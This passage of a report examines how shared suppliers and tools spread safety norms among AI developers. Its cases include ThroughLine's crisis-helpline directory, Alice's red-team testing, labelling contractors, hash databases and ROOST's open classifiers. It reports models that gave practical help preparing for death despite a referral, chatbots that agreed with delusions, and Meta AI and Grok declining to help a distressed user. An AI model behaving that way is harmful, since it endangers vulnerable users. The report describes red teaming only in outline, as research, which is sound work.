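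## Cases of suppliers that serve several AI developers

When the same phrase appears in two companies' policies, there is rarely an explanation of how it got there. Some suppliers are easier to trace because they name their customers or their customers name them. These cases can show that a supplier gives safety norms a route between AI developers, and sometimes who makes which decisions along it. They can't show how common such routes are, because researchers can't study suppliers that have to keep their clients secret. They also rarely include a comparison between customers and other companies, so they usually can't show whether the supplier's work made anyone safer.

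ThroughLine, which supplies crisis helplines, is the best documented case, because OpenAI and Anthropic both describe on their websites what it does for them. Alice, which tests AI models, claims more customers but publishes less about its work for each one. Outsourcing contractors supply workers, and most public information about their work for AI developers comes from journalists and interviews with workers.

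### From a worrying message to a helpline

ThroughLine, a New Zealand company, maintains a directory of crisis helplines and charges other companies to use it. Its founder, Elliot Taylor, came from youth work rather than a large platform. According to Blackbird, an investor in the company, he ran a youth charity and built a social media helpline whose volunteers supported teenagers in more than 50 countries. Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all hired ThroughLine in recent years, and that its network included 1,600 helplines in 180 countries. Customers can put a ready-made panel in their product, link to a web page in their own branding, or have their software query the directory.

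Anthropic has trained Claude to reply sympathetically when someone says they want to die, and to point them towards human help. In the Claude.ai app, Anthropic also runs a separate classifier that scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts, stories centred on suicide and, according to its published protocol, people asking how to help someone else. If the classifier finds any of these, a banner appears with ways to reach a local service, such as the Samaritans in Britain. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* adds that the banner then does not reappear for about two hours.

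ChatGPT works in much the same way. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* describes a small message, such as "Just checking in", that appears when OpenAI's systems find signs of distress in what someone types or, in its Atlas browser, on the pages they are viewing. Both developers write that they do not send conversations to the helplines, so the counsellor who answers does not know what the caller has told the chatbot.

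| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether a conversation suggests distress | The developer |
| What the chatbot itself replies | The developer |
| When the banner appears, and how often | The developer |
| Which crisis topics to cover, and whether to show a long or short list | The developer, from ThroughLine's options |
| What counts as a helpline, and which services qualify | ThroughLine |
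| The order of the list, and a country's "foremost" service | ThroughLine, unless the developer applies its own filters |
| What to tell the caller | The helpline |

The first three decisions probably matter most to the person in Leeds, and ThroughLine makes none of them. It assesses the helplines themselves. Its guide for customers' engineers defines a helpline as a free, confidential service in which a human offers emotional support in a crisis, without an appointment. ThroughLine scores each candidate on a nine-point scale, admits those that pass at least the seventh stage, and gives further details of the criteria on request. It also asks helplines to agree to standards of care, such as not judging callers and respecting their choices. Few AI developers would have the contacts to check all this in 180 countries, so buying the directory is sensible.

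The ranking is more debatable. A customer can request either every verified service for a country and topic, ordered by ThroughLine's algorithm, or a short list for screens with room for only one number. ThroughLine's *Priority Helpline Filtering*, which so far covers only suicidal thoughts, explains that a service on the short list must operate nationwide, keep long hours and accept everyone who calls. A helpline for gay teenagers would not qualify because it doesn't accept everyone, even though some gay teenagers would much rather call it than a general line. That is a reasonable compromise for a single chatbot, but if every major chatbot used the short list, those teenagers would see the same general number wherever they asked. OpenAI and Anthropic don't say on their help pages which list they use.

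The same document contains a rule that looks like good practice. When the short list for a country has two services, such as one for adults and one for children, the customer must show both or neither, unless it reliably knows the user's age. An engineer at a start-up might easily have shown only the first result. Because ThroughLine anticipated this mistake, every customer that follows its instructions avoids it.

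Any chatbot will have little to offer users in countries where no helpline operates, whoever supplies its helpline directory. ThroughLine says that only a quarter of countries with fewer than a million people have a helpline, and that up to 52 countries place legal restrictions on suicide, which can keep helplines from operating.

### Similar advice on two help pages

ThroughLine also works with AI developers on written material. OpenAI writes that it drafted its help page "in partnership with experts at ThroughLine", and Anthropic says it worked with the company on the answers to common questions about helplines.

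The two sets of answers have a lot in common. Both companies reassure readers that they needn't be in immediate danger to call, and that the responder won't push them to share more than they want. Both suggest switching from phone to text or chat if the line is busy. For people who don't know how to begin, OpenAI offers "I've never done this before. Can you help?" and Anthropic offers "I'm feeling nervous about this call." Only Anthropic includes a safety plan from Koko, a nonprofit, which people fill in when they feel steadier so that they have it in a crisis. OpenAI has a longer section on when a crisis line is the wrong service, such as when someone needs legal advice or regular therapy.

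This is better evidence of a supplier's influence than any match between the developers' usage policies, because both companies name the source. But the influence is modest, since most helplines would give the same advice and companies that consulted different suicide prevention charities might have published something similar.

Anthropic says it learned best practices for "empathetic crisis response" from ThroughLine and built them into its product, but it doesn't list them, so outsiders can't compare them with whatever OpenAI learned. Anthropic also draws on its own specialists and has begun working with the International Association for Suicide Prevention on how Claude should handle crisis conversations. ThroughLine is therefore one of several influences on how Claude responds, though it is close to the only one on the choice of helplines.

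ThroughLine has begun to interpret the law for its customers too. A notice above its *Privacy Policy* (2026) offers a free guide to complying with SB 243, a California law that requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain and publish a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Anthropic has published such a protocol, which names ThroughLine as the partner that provides the helplines. Edelman's theory would predict that regulators will come to regard a link to a helpline directory as the normal way to comply, but there is no sign yet that any regulator or court has done so. The law helps explain why many chatbots now refer users to helplines, and several use the same directory partly because they share a supplier.

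### What testers found

For *Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers*, a December 2025 article in The Verge, Hart told several chatbots from London that he was struggling and thinking of hurting himself, and asked for the number of a crisis line. ChatGPT and Gemini immediately gave him correct local services, and did the same for other countries when he changed his apparent location.

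The others did worse. Claude, Character.AI and DeepSeek referred him to American crisis lines, though some added a few international numbers or asked where he was. Meta AI refused to help, then offered services in Florida when he did not mention self-harm. Meta later said it had fixed a technical error. Grok also declined to engage but named an international association. Replika, a companion app, ignored the disclosure and asked how he had come up with its name.

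The two chatbots that passed both belong to ThroughLine customers, and OpenAI had announced its localised helplines on 20 November, according to Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Expands Localized Crisis Helplines in ChatGPT via ThroughlineCare* (2025). One reporter's conversations with each chatbot can expose a bad answer, but they can't show whether ThroughLine was responsible for the good ones. Hart's article never mentions ThroughLine, and Google had been showing local crisis lines in its search results for years. Anthropic is also a customer, but the article doesn't make clear whether Claude had its banner yet.

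Ash, an app its maker markets for mental health, comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. In late October it gave Hart only the American 988 line. In December its model repeated the wrong answer, but a pop-up offered correct local services and a link to "find a helpline". Find A Helpline is the name of ThroughLine's public directory, although Hart doesn't identify the supplier. The pop-up was correct even though the model was still wrong, which is a good argument for keeping the two systems separate.

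Seven of the products, including Ash, Meta AI and two smaller therapy apps, gave American phone numbers to a man in London. Meta AI and Claude could work out where he was when he asked. The products could all make the same mistake without sharing a directory. American training data and American staff are plausible reasons, and some of the small apps may run on a larger developer's model. A shared directory would have made these products more alike and also better.

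A helpline number is useful only if the chatbot offers it. In October 2026 Scale AI, which mainly sells labelled data to AI developers, released a test called DistressBench. *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recognised the distress but failed to refer the user to help in about 35% of test conversations. The problem was worst in longer conversations, where the models offered sympathy instead. All three companies are ThroughLine customers. If Scale AI tested the models outside the consumer apps, the results would not count help banners shown by a separate system, so real users may have fared somewhat better.

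A referral can also accompany a harmful answer. A study covered in Axios' *Study* (August 2026) found that models sometimes urged people to seek support but still gave them what they had asked for, such as practical help preparing for death. Older systems were more likely to give the harmful material with no warning. Anyone who counts only referrals would record a harmful answer as a success if it included one.

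Clinicians working with the company Mpathic found another weakness that the models shared. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that 50 clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide risk, and that the models generally handled explicit statements better than ambiguous ones. All the chatbots did worse on eating disorders, where the warning signs can look like an interest in dieting or fitness. Developers have to detect these signs themselves, since ThroughLine's directory does not do it. Each developer built its own detector, yet they all share this weakness, perhaps because subtle cues are hard for everyone to detect.

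Some experts doubt that referral is enough. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told Hart that flashing a number at someone is a rather "passive response", and wants plans that reach people before they need a crisis line. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, credits Claude with integrated crisis resources but still advises teenagers not to use it for emotional support. If Wright is correct, a cheap and reliable referral service could make the problem look solved at several companies at once. ThroughLine also seems to think a list of numbers has limits, since its newer product is a chatbot that asks people what they need before suggesting a service.

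### A plan for violent extremism

ThroughLine hopes to offer something similar for people drawn to violent extremism. Reuters reported in April 2026 that ThroughLine was discussing this with the Christchurch Call, an initiative against online extremism that began after the 2019 terrorist attack in New Zealand. The Call would advise, and ThroughLine would build a chatbot trained to talk to people who show signs of extremism and refer them to human services. ThroughLine was testing the technology but had no release date. An adviser to the Call also hoped to offer it to gaming forum moderators and parents.

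The plan came soon after OpenAI revealed that it had banned, without telling the police, the account of a person who later carried out a school shooting in Canada. Taylor argues that when a chatbot shuts down a troubling conversation, nobody else learns of the crisis and the person may still be without help. That is a good reason to offer a referral as well as a ban, but companies would still need to decide when to call the police. Taylor said that ThroughLine had yet to decide on follow-up measures such as alerts to the authorities.

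False alarms also do more harm when the detector is looking for extremism rather than suicide risk. A novelist who gets a suicide helpline banner can dismiss it, and Anthropic says it prefers offering unneeded support to missing someone. A history student whom a chatbot mistakes for a potential terrorist may be insulted, and could face much worse if an alert went to the police. Companies also disagree far more about what counts as extremism than about suicidal intent, so a single supplier's definition would matter more, even if each developer still ran its own detector.

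The Christchurch Call Foundation may also help judge the results. In *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, Windeler and Rice announce that the foundation is developing a benchmark with Digital Public Square for how chatbots handle conversations about violent extremism. If the tool and the test use the same description of radicalisation, a chatbot could score well and still miss people who don't fit it. Having other specialists write part of the test would be an inexpensive precaution.

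### Alice's record of platform abuse

Alice, known as ActiveFence until January 2026, sells knowledge of how people abuse technology. For most of its history, its analysts tracked fraud rings, extremist networks and manipulation campaigns on large platforms. They recorded their findings in a collection called Rabbit Hole. SiliconANGLE's *Alice raises $140M as its AI security business grows more than 500%* (2026) reports that this collection now supplies the test cases Alice runs against AI models.

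AI developers buy tests of their models before release. Alice's researchers imitate malicious users, or give a model tasks to carry out on its own, and look for harmful or unpredictable behaviour. Businesses that use the finished models buy guardrails, software that checks what goes into and comes out of a model against the customer's own policies. When it announced its $140 million funding round in August 2026, Alice (2026) said it worked with eight of the ten leading AI labs. An earlier company description, which AI Data Analytics Network reproduces, gives the number as seven. Alice names Anthropic, Google and Cohere but not the rest, and "works with" could mean one small contract, tests of every new model, or something in between. The claim is plausible, but it can't be used to estimate how much these labs depend on Alice.

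Suppose Alice's analysts notice that fraudsters on a dating site are using a new story to extract money. They record the tactic as fraud. Testers then write requests for help with a similar scheme and try them on models from several developers. Each developer finds out where its model complied and trains it to refuse. A few months later, several chatbots may be better at refusing to help with the same scam, although their developers never discussed it.

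In this process, Alice decides which sites and languages to watch, which incidents to test for, and often what counts as a failed answer. That last decision is hard for outsiders to see. For example, a chatbot's explanation of how a romance scam works might help a scammer or warn a potential victim, and a tester has to decide whether to mark it as a failure. The developer can overrule the tester, but only if it notices the disagreement.

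The collection's history suggests that it may also have few examples of harm without an attacker. *Why We Became Alice* (Bar, 2026) describes the company's earlier work as "Human vs. Human", protecting people from material that other people created. But some of the worst alleged harms from chatbots involve no attacker. A lonely person may become dependent on a chatbot, or a chatbot may agree with someone's delusions because it has learned to agree. Analysts who spent years following fraud rings would have recorded few cases like these. Alice now has more than 150 researchers studying how AI systems fail, so it may well be filling the gap.

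Such a gap is less likely to become a shared blind spot if developers also run their own tests. If Alice's tests covered 90% of the kinds of harm that matter, developers that relied on Alice alone would all miss the same 10%. If each developer also ran its own tests, and these independently caught 80% of any kind of harm, each would miss only 2%, and different developers would mostly miss different things. Anthropic, for example, has run its own tests of whether Claude encourages delusions and how it handles long conversations about suicide. Alice seems to add to such work at the largest labs, but a smaller company that can't afford a testing team may rely on Alice much more heavily.

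Customers that buy both testing and guardrails from Alice face a related problem, because a harm missing from Alice's collection of attacks could get past both. Eric Levine, one of Alice's investors, describes a loop in which attacks seen in the wild "seed the tests" and the tests "tune the guardrails". This should let Alice use attacks on one customer to protect the others, but it also means that the two layers offer less protection than they appear to.

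Alice publishes little about results for its customers. In November 2026 it released a test of 14 image generators on 1,510 hostile requests and reported that half of the outputs were unsafe. This suggests its testers can find faults, at least by Alice's own standard of safety, but it doesn't show whether customers' models had fewer faults than others or improved after Alice tested them. In its August announcement, Alice also emphasised a finding from the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review, that people can still break well-defended models at a high rate. SiliconANGLE's account of the review adds that such attacks have become harder to carry out, a finding Alice has less reason to mention because it sells protection.

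### How contractors turn a rule into labels

Outsourcing contractors have a different kind of influence, because they normally apply rules their clients write. Sama, a company with an office in Nairobi, is the best-known example from before ChatGPT. It began moderating posts for Facebook in 2019. In late 2021 OpenAI hired it to label text about sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, so that OpenAI could train a classifier to recognise such material.

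Billy Perrigo of Time magazine reported in January 2023 that Sama's labellers on the OpenAI project took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama had ended its work for OpenAI in early 2022, months ahead of schedule, after a dispute over a separate project to collect images, and it stopped moderating content for Facebook in 2023. Sama sold similar work to a platform and an AI developer, but this doesn't show that Facebook's rules reached OpenAI, which gave the workers its own categories.

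The contractor's workers have to apply a client's category in thousands of separate decisions. Suppose a developer wants a classifier for text that encourages self-harm. It sends the contractor guidelines with a definition and examples of text that does and doesn't qualify, perhaps a post urging someone to cut themselves and a leaflet on spotting the signs of self-harm. To calibrate their judgments, ten workers label the same 100 passages, compare their answers and send the client the passages they disagree on. The client rules on each, and its rulings become new examples.

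Once regular work begins, the contractor checks quality by mixing in passages whose answers the client has already settled, or by having a senior reviewer relabel a sample. A worker who matches 190 of 200 expected answers gets a quality score of 95%. Contracts often set a minimum score, and workers who fall below it can expect to get more training or lose the assignment.

These scores measure agreement with the client, who may be wrong. Suppose 4% of the passages are memoirs of recovery, which the client's answers wrongly mark as encouraging self-harm. A worker who labels everything correctly will score 96%, while one who copies the client's error will score 100%. A supervisor will explain the first worker's "mistakes", and after a few weeks everyone may agree, leaving no disagreement to expose the error. The classifier will then learn to flag memoirs of recovery.

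A contractor's judgement matters most when the client's guidelines don't cover a case. Perrigo reported on a document in which a Sama worker asked OpenAI how to label an ambiguous piece of fiction about an assault, but the document recorded no answer. Work continues while such questions are open, so someone has to choose a label. A supervisor who has handled similar questions for another client might well reuse that client's answer, which would carry a norm between the two companies without either of them knowing. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have documented an example.

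### Workers who moderate, label and red-team

For *AURA* (2024), Zhang, Amores and colleagues surveyed 67 workers and interviewed 22 between June and August 2023 about their work in moderation, data labelling and red teaming. Fourteen of the 22 interviewees did more than one of these jobs, and three did all of them. In the survey, only 25 of the 67 did more than one, but four of the nine red teamers did all three, which suggests that experience of judging platform content reaches the testing of AI models.

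Zhang and colleagues promised anonymity and did not collect employers' names, so they can't say whether any of their 22 interviewees worked for several AI developers. They recruited through technology companies as well as vendors, and only four interviewees described themselves as contractors. Their findings may therefore apply less to outsourced workers in poorer countries than to staff with more secure jobs.

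The interviews show how working conditions can affect the labels. Many participants felt pressured to work long hours because their employers measured productivity by time spent or volume reviewed. One said that becoming hardened to harmful material could cloud judgement. A worker who has to finish a batch has little reason to report that a category makes no sense. If a contractor uses the same targets for every client, the clients may all hear too little about faults in their guidelines, even when the guidelines have nothing in common.

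Red teaming puts different demands on people, who have to think like an abuser and try to get the model to help. One participant described reading white supremacist blogs to learn the language and share it with the team. Zhang and colleagues found that people who were better at making a model produce harmful output could feel worse about having done it. The red teamers in the survey spent a median of 15 hours a week with such material, far less than most participants, but several interviewees expected the workload to grow.

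*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI companies are repeating the early history of content moderation. It notes that red teams look for harms strikingly similar to those content moderators look for, including hate speech, sexual content, terrorism and self-harm, and that companies again decide privately what counts. It also describes the work moving from employees to vendors, often overseas. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI consulted more than 50 outside experts, mainly from trust and safety and cybersecurity, who would naturally test for the harms they already knew.

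The article is an essay and not an empirical study, as Gillespie and colleagues say. Two of them, Mary Gray and Jina Suh, also worked on the AURA study, so the two papers don't provide fully independent support. Gillespie and colleagues also describe each company as developing its own version of red teaming, with its own definitions and priorities. This is some evidence that contractors have not yet made testing uniform, at least among companies large enough to run their own teams.

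Anthropic relied less on experts in its early research, when it asked several hundred untrained crowdworkers to make a chatbot behave badly and judge whether its replies were harmful. People without a background in moderation may try things a specialist would not, though they may also miss coded language that a specialist would recognise. An even wider range of people took part at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, where more than 2,000 volunteers tested large models. Gillespie and colleagues doubt that such volunteer work can easily grow to meet the need, and worry about asking members of marginalised groups to relive abuse for a company's benefit.

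Some red teamers in the AURA study worked from a prepared list of prompts. One liked this because they could think, "okay, I didn't come up with this". With a list, testers don't have to invent cruel prompts themselves, and a developer can compare one model with the next. But a contractor that used the same list for every client would tend to find the same kinds of fault each time. Asking testers to go beyond the list would probably reveal more, but more of them would have to write harmful prompts that go against their own beliefs. One participant had heard that the employer's well-being sessions "are not for vendors".

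## Cases of shared lists, tools and guidance from industry bodies

Platforms and AI developers can adopt the same safety norms without hiring the same firm, because they also pool resources, often through nonprofits they help fund. Some of these resources, such as lists of forbidden images, contain decisions that other people have already made. Others are software to which each company adds its own rules. Lists should spread norms much more easily than software with no built-in rules, although shared software usually comes with some.

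### How companies match known images

Most of these arrangements follow a model that companies first used against child abuse images. An analyst confirms that an image shows child sexual abuse, working at a body such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports, or Britain's Internet Watch Foundation. Software turns the image into a hash, a code calculated from its contents, and the body adds the code to a list. Companies receive the codes and never need to hold the images. When someone uploads a picture, the company's software calculates its code and checks it against the list. If it matches, the company can block the upload and report it before anyone else sees it.

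With an exact hash, changing a single pixel produces a completely different code, so an abuser could evade the check by resaving the file. Companies therefore also use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when two images look alike, according to the Atlantic Council's *Building Open Trust and Safety Tools* (2023). Real codes are much longer, but suppose the code for a known image is 12, 40, 7, 33. A resaved copy might be 12, 41, 7, 32, a total difference of 2, while an unrelated holiday photo might differ by 60. A company that treats any difference below 5 as a match will catch the copy and ignore the holiday photo. Raising the limit would catch more heavily edited copies but also wrongly flag more innocent pictures.

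The researcher Hany Farid and Microsoft developed PhotoDNA, the best-known perceptual hash, in 2009. Facebook began using it in 2010, Twitter in 2011 and Google in 2016, according to *The Rise of Content Cartels* by the legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2020). Small services don't have to build their own version, because Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare all let other companies check uploads through their systems. However, the method finds only images that somebody has already identified, so it misses images newly generated by AI models.

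Even this list has caused problems. In 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation mistakenly listed the cover of *Virgin Killer*, an album by the rock band Scorpions. British internet providers then blocked the band's Wikipedia entry, and most people in the UK temporarily could not edit any page on the site.

### The same method for terrorist material

In 2016 the large platforms were reluctant to build a similar database for terrorist material. One technology executive predicted that once governments heard of it, "they would all come knocking". But after the attacks in Paris and Brussels, European legislators threatened new laws if companies did not act voluntarily, and by the end of the year the platforms had announced a shared database. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism later took over running it. The threat of legislation probably did more than PhotoDNA's example to bring the companies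 together, but PhotoDNA gave them a design to copy.

Hash matching works better for child abuse imagery than for terrorist content. The software can detect that two files show the same thing, but not why someone posted them. For child abuse imagery that is nearly always enough, because the image is illegal regardless of who posts it or how they caption it. A video of an execution, however, might come from a recruiter, a journalist or someone collecting evidence of war crimes. The Syrian Archive, which preserves such evidence, has been in a long dispute with YouTube, which deleted more than 100,000 of its videos. Those deletions applied only to YouTube, but if a platform adds the same kind of video to the shared database, other members may remove it too, and the archive would have to appeal to each of them.

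Members are free to decide what to do with a match, but someone has to look at the video first, and Douek points out that most small members can't spare the staff. A larger company's judgement about what glorifies terrorism therefore easily becomes the rule for them.

Outsiders have had little chance to check those judgements. After the Christchurch shooting in 2019, members reported adding more than 800 new hashes, but outsiders couldn't tell whether any came from news reports that used a few seconds of the attacker's footage. The forum's first transparency report, published later that year, was about 1,500 words long. Its main measure was the number of hashes in the database, which members can increase by adding material whether or not it belongs there.

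Sharing can work well without a universal definition. StopNCII.org, run by a British charity, helps adults whose intimate pictures have circulated without their consent. They create a hash of the picture on their own device, so the picture never leaves it, and participating companies use the hash to look for copies. The person in the picture is the best judge of whether they consented, so the companies have little to disagree about.

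### Facebook's list of dangerous organisations

A company that wants to remove terrorist propaganda has to decide which groups are terrorists. Facebook kept its list secret, but The Intercept published a leaked copy in *Revealed* in October 2021. The list had more than 4,000 names. Facebook banned all of them from its services and limited what other people could say about them. Under the rules at the time, users could not praise a group in the strictest tier, even for something peaceful.

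Facebook had taken most of the names in the terrorism category from the US government. Nearly 1,000 entries cited a Treasury sanctions list, and many included passport or telephone numbers from it. Other entries cited SITE, the private tracker whose influence on moderation rules Metwally described, or the Terrorism Research & Analysis Consortium, which sells access to a database of alleged extremists. Michael Scheuer, who once led the CIA's unit on Osama bin Laden, had complained years earlier that SITE tended to choose the "most warlike translation" of Arabic words. If he was right, a platform that relied on SITE could have adopted the same tendency.

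One entry in Facebook's lists carried a note that it had been "escalated by" a senior Google employee who had worked on terrorism for the US government. Facebook said it does not collaborate with other technology companies on its lists. A single tip hardly amounts to joint list-making, so both the note and the denial may be accurate. The note is still unusually direct evidence because it links a specific Facebook entry to a Google employee.

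Sanctions lists also have a different purpose from moderation rules. The Treasury uses them to put financial pressure on foreign adversaries, so Facebook's strictest tier included the Iran Tractor Manufacturing Company alongside the militant group al-Shabab. Facebook maintained that the law required these removals, according to Just Security's *So, What Does Facebook Take Down?*. If so, other American platforms would have had to ban the same organizations whether or not they had seen Facebook's list.

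The gaps in an official list can spread too. The US government keeps no equivalent list of domestic white supremacist groups, and Douek gives this as one reason Facebook and Twitter removed Islamic State supporters more often than white supremacists. Facebook replied to The Intercept that it had banned more than 250 white supremacist groups, while the UN, the EU and five national governments had together designated 13. That is a good answer for Facebook, which had more than 350 specialists working on dangerous organisations, but a start-up with three safety staff would be much more likely to copy the official list, gaps included.

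A list of names also doesn't settle the hardest part of the job, which is deciding how to treat posts that mention those names. Under Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* policy, quoting a banned group can count as supporting it, unless the caption condemns the group, discusses it neutrally or is part of news reporting. Two companies with identical lists could still disagree about most posts that mention a listed group.

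### Content cartels and small services

Douek uses the term "content cartel" for arrangements in which platforms work together to remove material or users without adequate oversight. Someone whose post disappears from several services may never learn which company made the original decision. The public may also think that several companies reached the same conclusion independently when they all relied on one company's decision.

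During the Hong Kong protests of 2019, Twitter, Facebook and Google announced at about the same time that they had removed Chinese influence operations. Facebook had started its investigation after a tip from Twitter, and Google said only that its removals were consistent with what the other two had announced. The three announcements were therefore much weaker evidence than three independent investigations would have been. Researchers later found that Twitter had removed innocent accounts and missed some coordinated ones. Twitter took most of the criticism because it was the only company to release its data, and nobody could check the other two for the same mistakes.

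The best reply to Douek is that small services can't do this work alone, and she gives a good example herself. JustPaste.it, a text-sharing site that one 26-year-old man ran from Poland, became popular with people spreading Islamic State propaganda. He struggled to moderate posts in Arabic, and one option was to remove everything in the language. Joining the counter-terrorism forum gave him a less drastic way to deal with the propaganda. Using a larger company's judgement in this case protected far more speech than it threatened.

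The cost of building such systems also protects large companies from competition. YouTube has spent more than $100 million on software to detect copyright violations. When Cloudflare made its child safety scanner free to customers, it said that a company had to "get big to get into the club" with access to these tools, but increasingly needed the tools to grow.

Douek accepts most of this. She would let companies share detection technology where material is illegal, fairly easy to define and too expensive for each of them to find alone. Where speech is legal but disputed, she wants each company to make its own decision and defend it in public. For cases in between, she would consider how accurate the technology is, how much harm is at stake and how contested the category is. She also proposes that a successful appeal at one company should correct the shared database for everyone. That would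 remove much of the danger, because the correction would reach every company that the mistake had reached.

The Atlantic Council consulted about 50 practitioners in 2023. Some feared that everyone would default to whichever shared database was cheapest and easiest to use. But many also wanted a central organisation to maintain free tools, especially for work that is much the same at every company, such as sorting reports into queues, which companies need whether or not they allow nudity.

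### ROOST's free software

ROOST, short for Robust Open Online Safety Tools, is close to what those practitioners asked for. It launched in February 2025 with more than $27 million for its first four years. Its founding partners include OpenAI, Google, Discord, Roblox, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and several foundations, according to ROOST's *Leading Technology Companies and Foundations Back New Initiative* (2025). Meta, Reddit and Snap were absent from the launch. Discord's chief legal officer, Clint Smith, chairs the board. Discord had been a customer of the vendor Smyte and had to build its own replacement after Twitter bought Smyte and shut it off in 2018.

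ROOST's tools are open source, so anyone may copy and change the code. When Twitter bought Smyte, it took Smyte's tools away from their users. An investor could not do that to ROOST's tools, even by buying every company that contributes to them. The tools still need to be kept up to date, and ROOST has taken on that job.

ROOST has two main programs, Osprey and Coop. Osprey watches for suspicious behaviour and applies rules written by the company using it. For example, if 40 new accounts post the same link within a minute, a rule could suspend them or pass them to an investigator. Coop handles human review. It puts a reported post in the right queue, shows the moderator the context, records the decision and can send a report to NCMEC. Discord donated Osprey, and ROOST acquired Coop's technology from a company called Cove (François, 2025, *ROOST in Review*). François, ROOST's president, also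 wrote that some of the most urgently needed components for child safety were still unavailable as open source at the end of 2025.

Bluesky, a social network, ran more than 45 million events a day through Osprey by early 2026. Its first set of automatic rules triggered more than 100,000 enforcement actions a day, ROOST reported. Discord has also brought the improved open version back into its own systems, according to ROOST's *Introducing Osprey v1.0*. One unnamed company estimates that Coop cut its annual spending on safety tools by about 95%, according to ROOST's *Coop 1.0*. These are good signs that the software works and saves money, but they don't show whether Bluesky suspended the right accounts.

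The programs let customers define harm, but they still involve choices about how a safety team should work. In Coop's settings, an administrator can turn appeals on or off and can require moderators to select the policy behind each decision. Small companies often keep default settings, so ROOST could make appeals more common across many services by having them on from the start.

### Bring your own policy

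When ROOST launched, Platformer reported that it was making only tools and that platforms would have to write the rules. ROOST kept to this in October 2025, when it and OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a free model that checks content against whatever policy it is given, an approach ROOST calls "bring your own policy".

A conventional safety classifier is trained on labelled examples without the rule used to label them, so a company that changes the rule has to retrain the classifier. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the company sends a written policy with each piece of content, and the model returns a decision and its reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating. A forum that welcomes such posts could use the same model with the opposite policy.

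ROOST also started a model community, where safety staff can exchange advice, test results and sample policies, and tell the model's developers what isn't working. At its first hackathon, in December 2025, 75 people from companies, universities and nonprofits tried out policies and looked for weaknesses. One group tested the model without a policy to look for built-in biases. A model with such biases may not apply every customer's rules equally well.

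In March 2026 OpenAI used the community to release six ready-made policies for protecting teenagers. They cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities and challenges, romantic or violent role play, and age-restricted goods. ROOST had not written them, so Platformer's description was still correct, but companies could now get a tool and rules for it in the same place.

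### Who helped write the teen policies

OpenAI based the policies partly on its own experience and on research about how teenagers develop. Two outside organisations, the nonprofit Common Sense Media and everyone.ai, helped decide what the policies should cover, how to structure them and how to treat difficult cases, according to OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI open-sources teen safety policies for developers amid mounting lawsuits* describes everyone.ai as an AI safety consultancy. If that is accurate, a consultancy helped write rules that any developer can now install for free, so its work could reach further than most consultants' work for private clients.

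The advisers have knowledge that most developers lack, but Common Sense Media is not a detached reviewer of OpenAI's work. In January 2026 the two organisations announced that they had combined their competing proposals into one California ballot measure on children's use of AI (Common Sense Media, 2026). LAist reported that other online safety groups said the measure would shield technology companies from accountability. The six policies may still be good, but approval from Common Sense Media is weaker evidence of their quality than approval from a group with no such partnership.

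Everyone.ai seems to have thought OpenAI's six policies were incomplete. Its chief scientist, Mathilde Cerioli, called content policies an important first step and said everyone.ai had written another policy, on chatbots that encourage exclusive relationships or too much reliance. A classifier that judges one message at a time could easily miss this kind of harm, because each message may be kind and harmless on its own. A developer that installed only OpenAI's policies might never look for it.

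### Starting point or default

OpenAI describes the policies as a starting point, encourages developers to adapt them, and says they do not reflect all of its internal safeguards. Its announcement came too early to include figures on use, so it does not show whether developers adapt the policies.

The way companies used older tools suggests that large, experienced teams will modify the shared tools they adopt. Practitioners told the Atlantic Council that many services used Yahoo's free pornography detector only as a first signal and built their own rules on top. Adelin Cai, who co-founded the field's professional association, had seen several companies buy screening or keyword lists and customise them heavily, and these companies had staff who knew what they wanted to change.

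*Open Collaboration in Action*, by Chang, Jernite and Shen, reported in December 2025 that gpt-oss-safeguard, which requires users to write their own definition of what to detect, had passed 40,000 downloads a month. A ready-made classifier for sexual images had 90.5 million, over 2,000 times as many. The comparison is imperfect because gpt-oss-safeguard was six weeks old and needs far more computing power, and because automated systems can download the same file repeatedly. Still, demand is obviously enormous for a detector that works without anyone having to write a definition.

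OpenAI also supplies a test set for each policy so that developers can check the effect of their edits before using them, according to OpenAI's *Teen Safety Policy Pack*. This is good practice, since a small change in wording can have surprising results. But it could also discourage developers from deliberately departing from OpenAI's policies. Suppose a developer of fantasy games edits a policy to let 16-year-olds role-play a sword fight, and the test set labels such a scene as a violation. The developer's score will fall even though the edited policy works as intended. A careful developer would relabel the examples, but one in a hurry might assume the edit was a mistake and restore OpenAI's wording. The contractors' workers described earlier were under similar pressure, because their scores measured agreement with the client.

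Regulation could make the templates more attractive. One of the five proposals in OpenAI's *A European Youth Safety Blueprint for AI Chatbots* is that lawmakers should require AI providers to have safety policies for under-18s. Providers wouldn't have to adopt OpenAI's wording, but a small company that suddenly needed such a policy could use a template for free.

Under "bring your own policy", companies will therefore probably continue to differ where they already have strong views and staff to write them down. Elsewhere, the templates are likely to become the default. This could still be an improvement, since many small developers would otherwise write a rushed policy or none. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media made that argument when he said the policies would help set a "meaningful safety floor". The risk lies in what the six policies leave out, and it grows if developers treat them as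 sufficient.

### Child safety promises for generative AI

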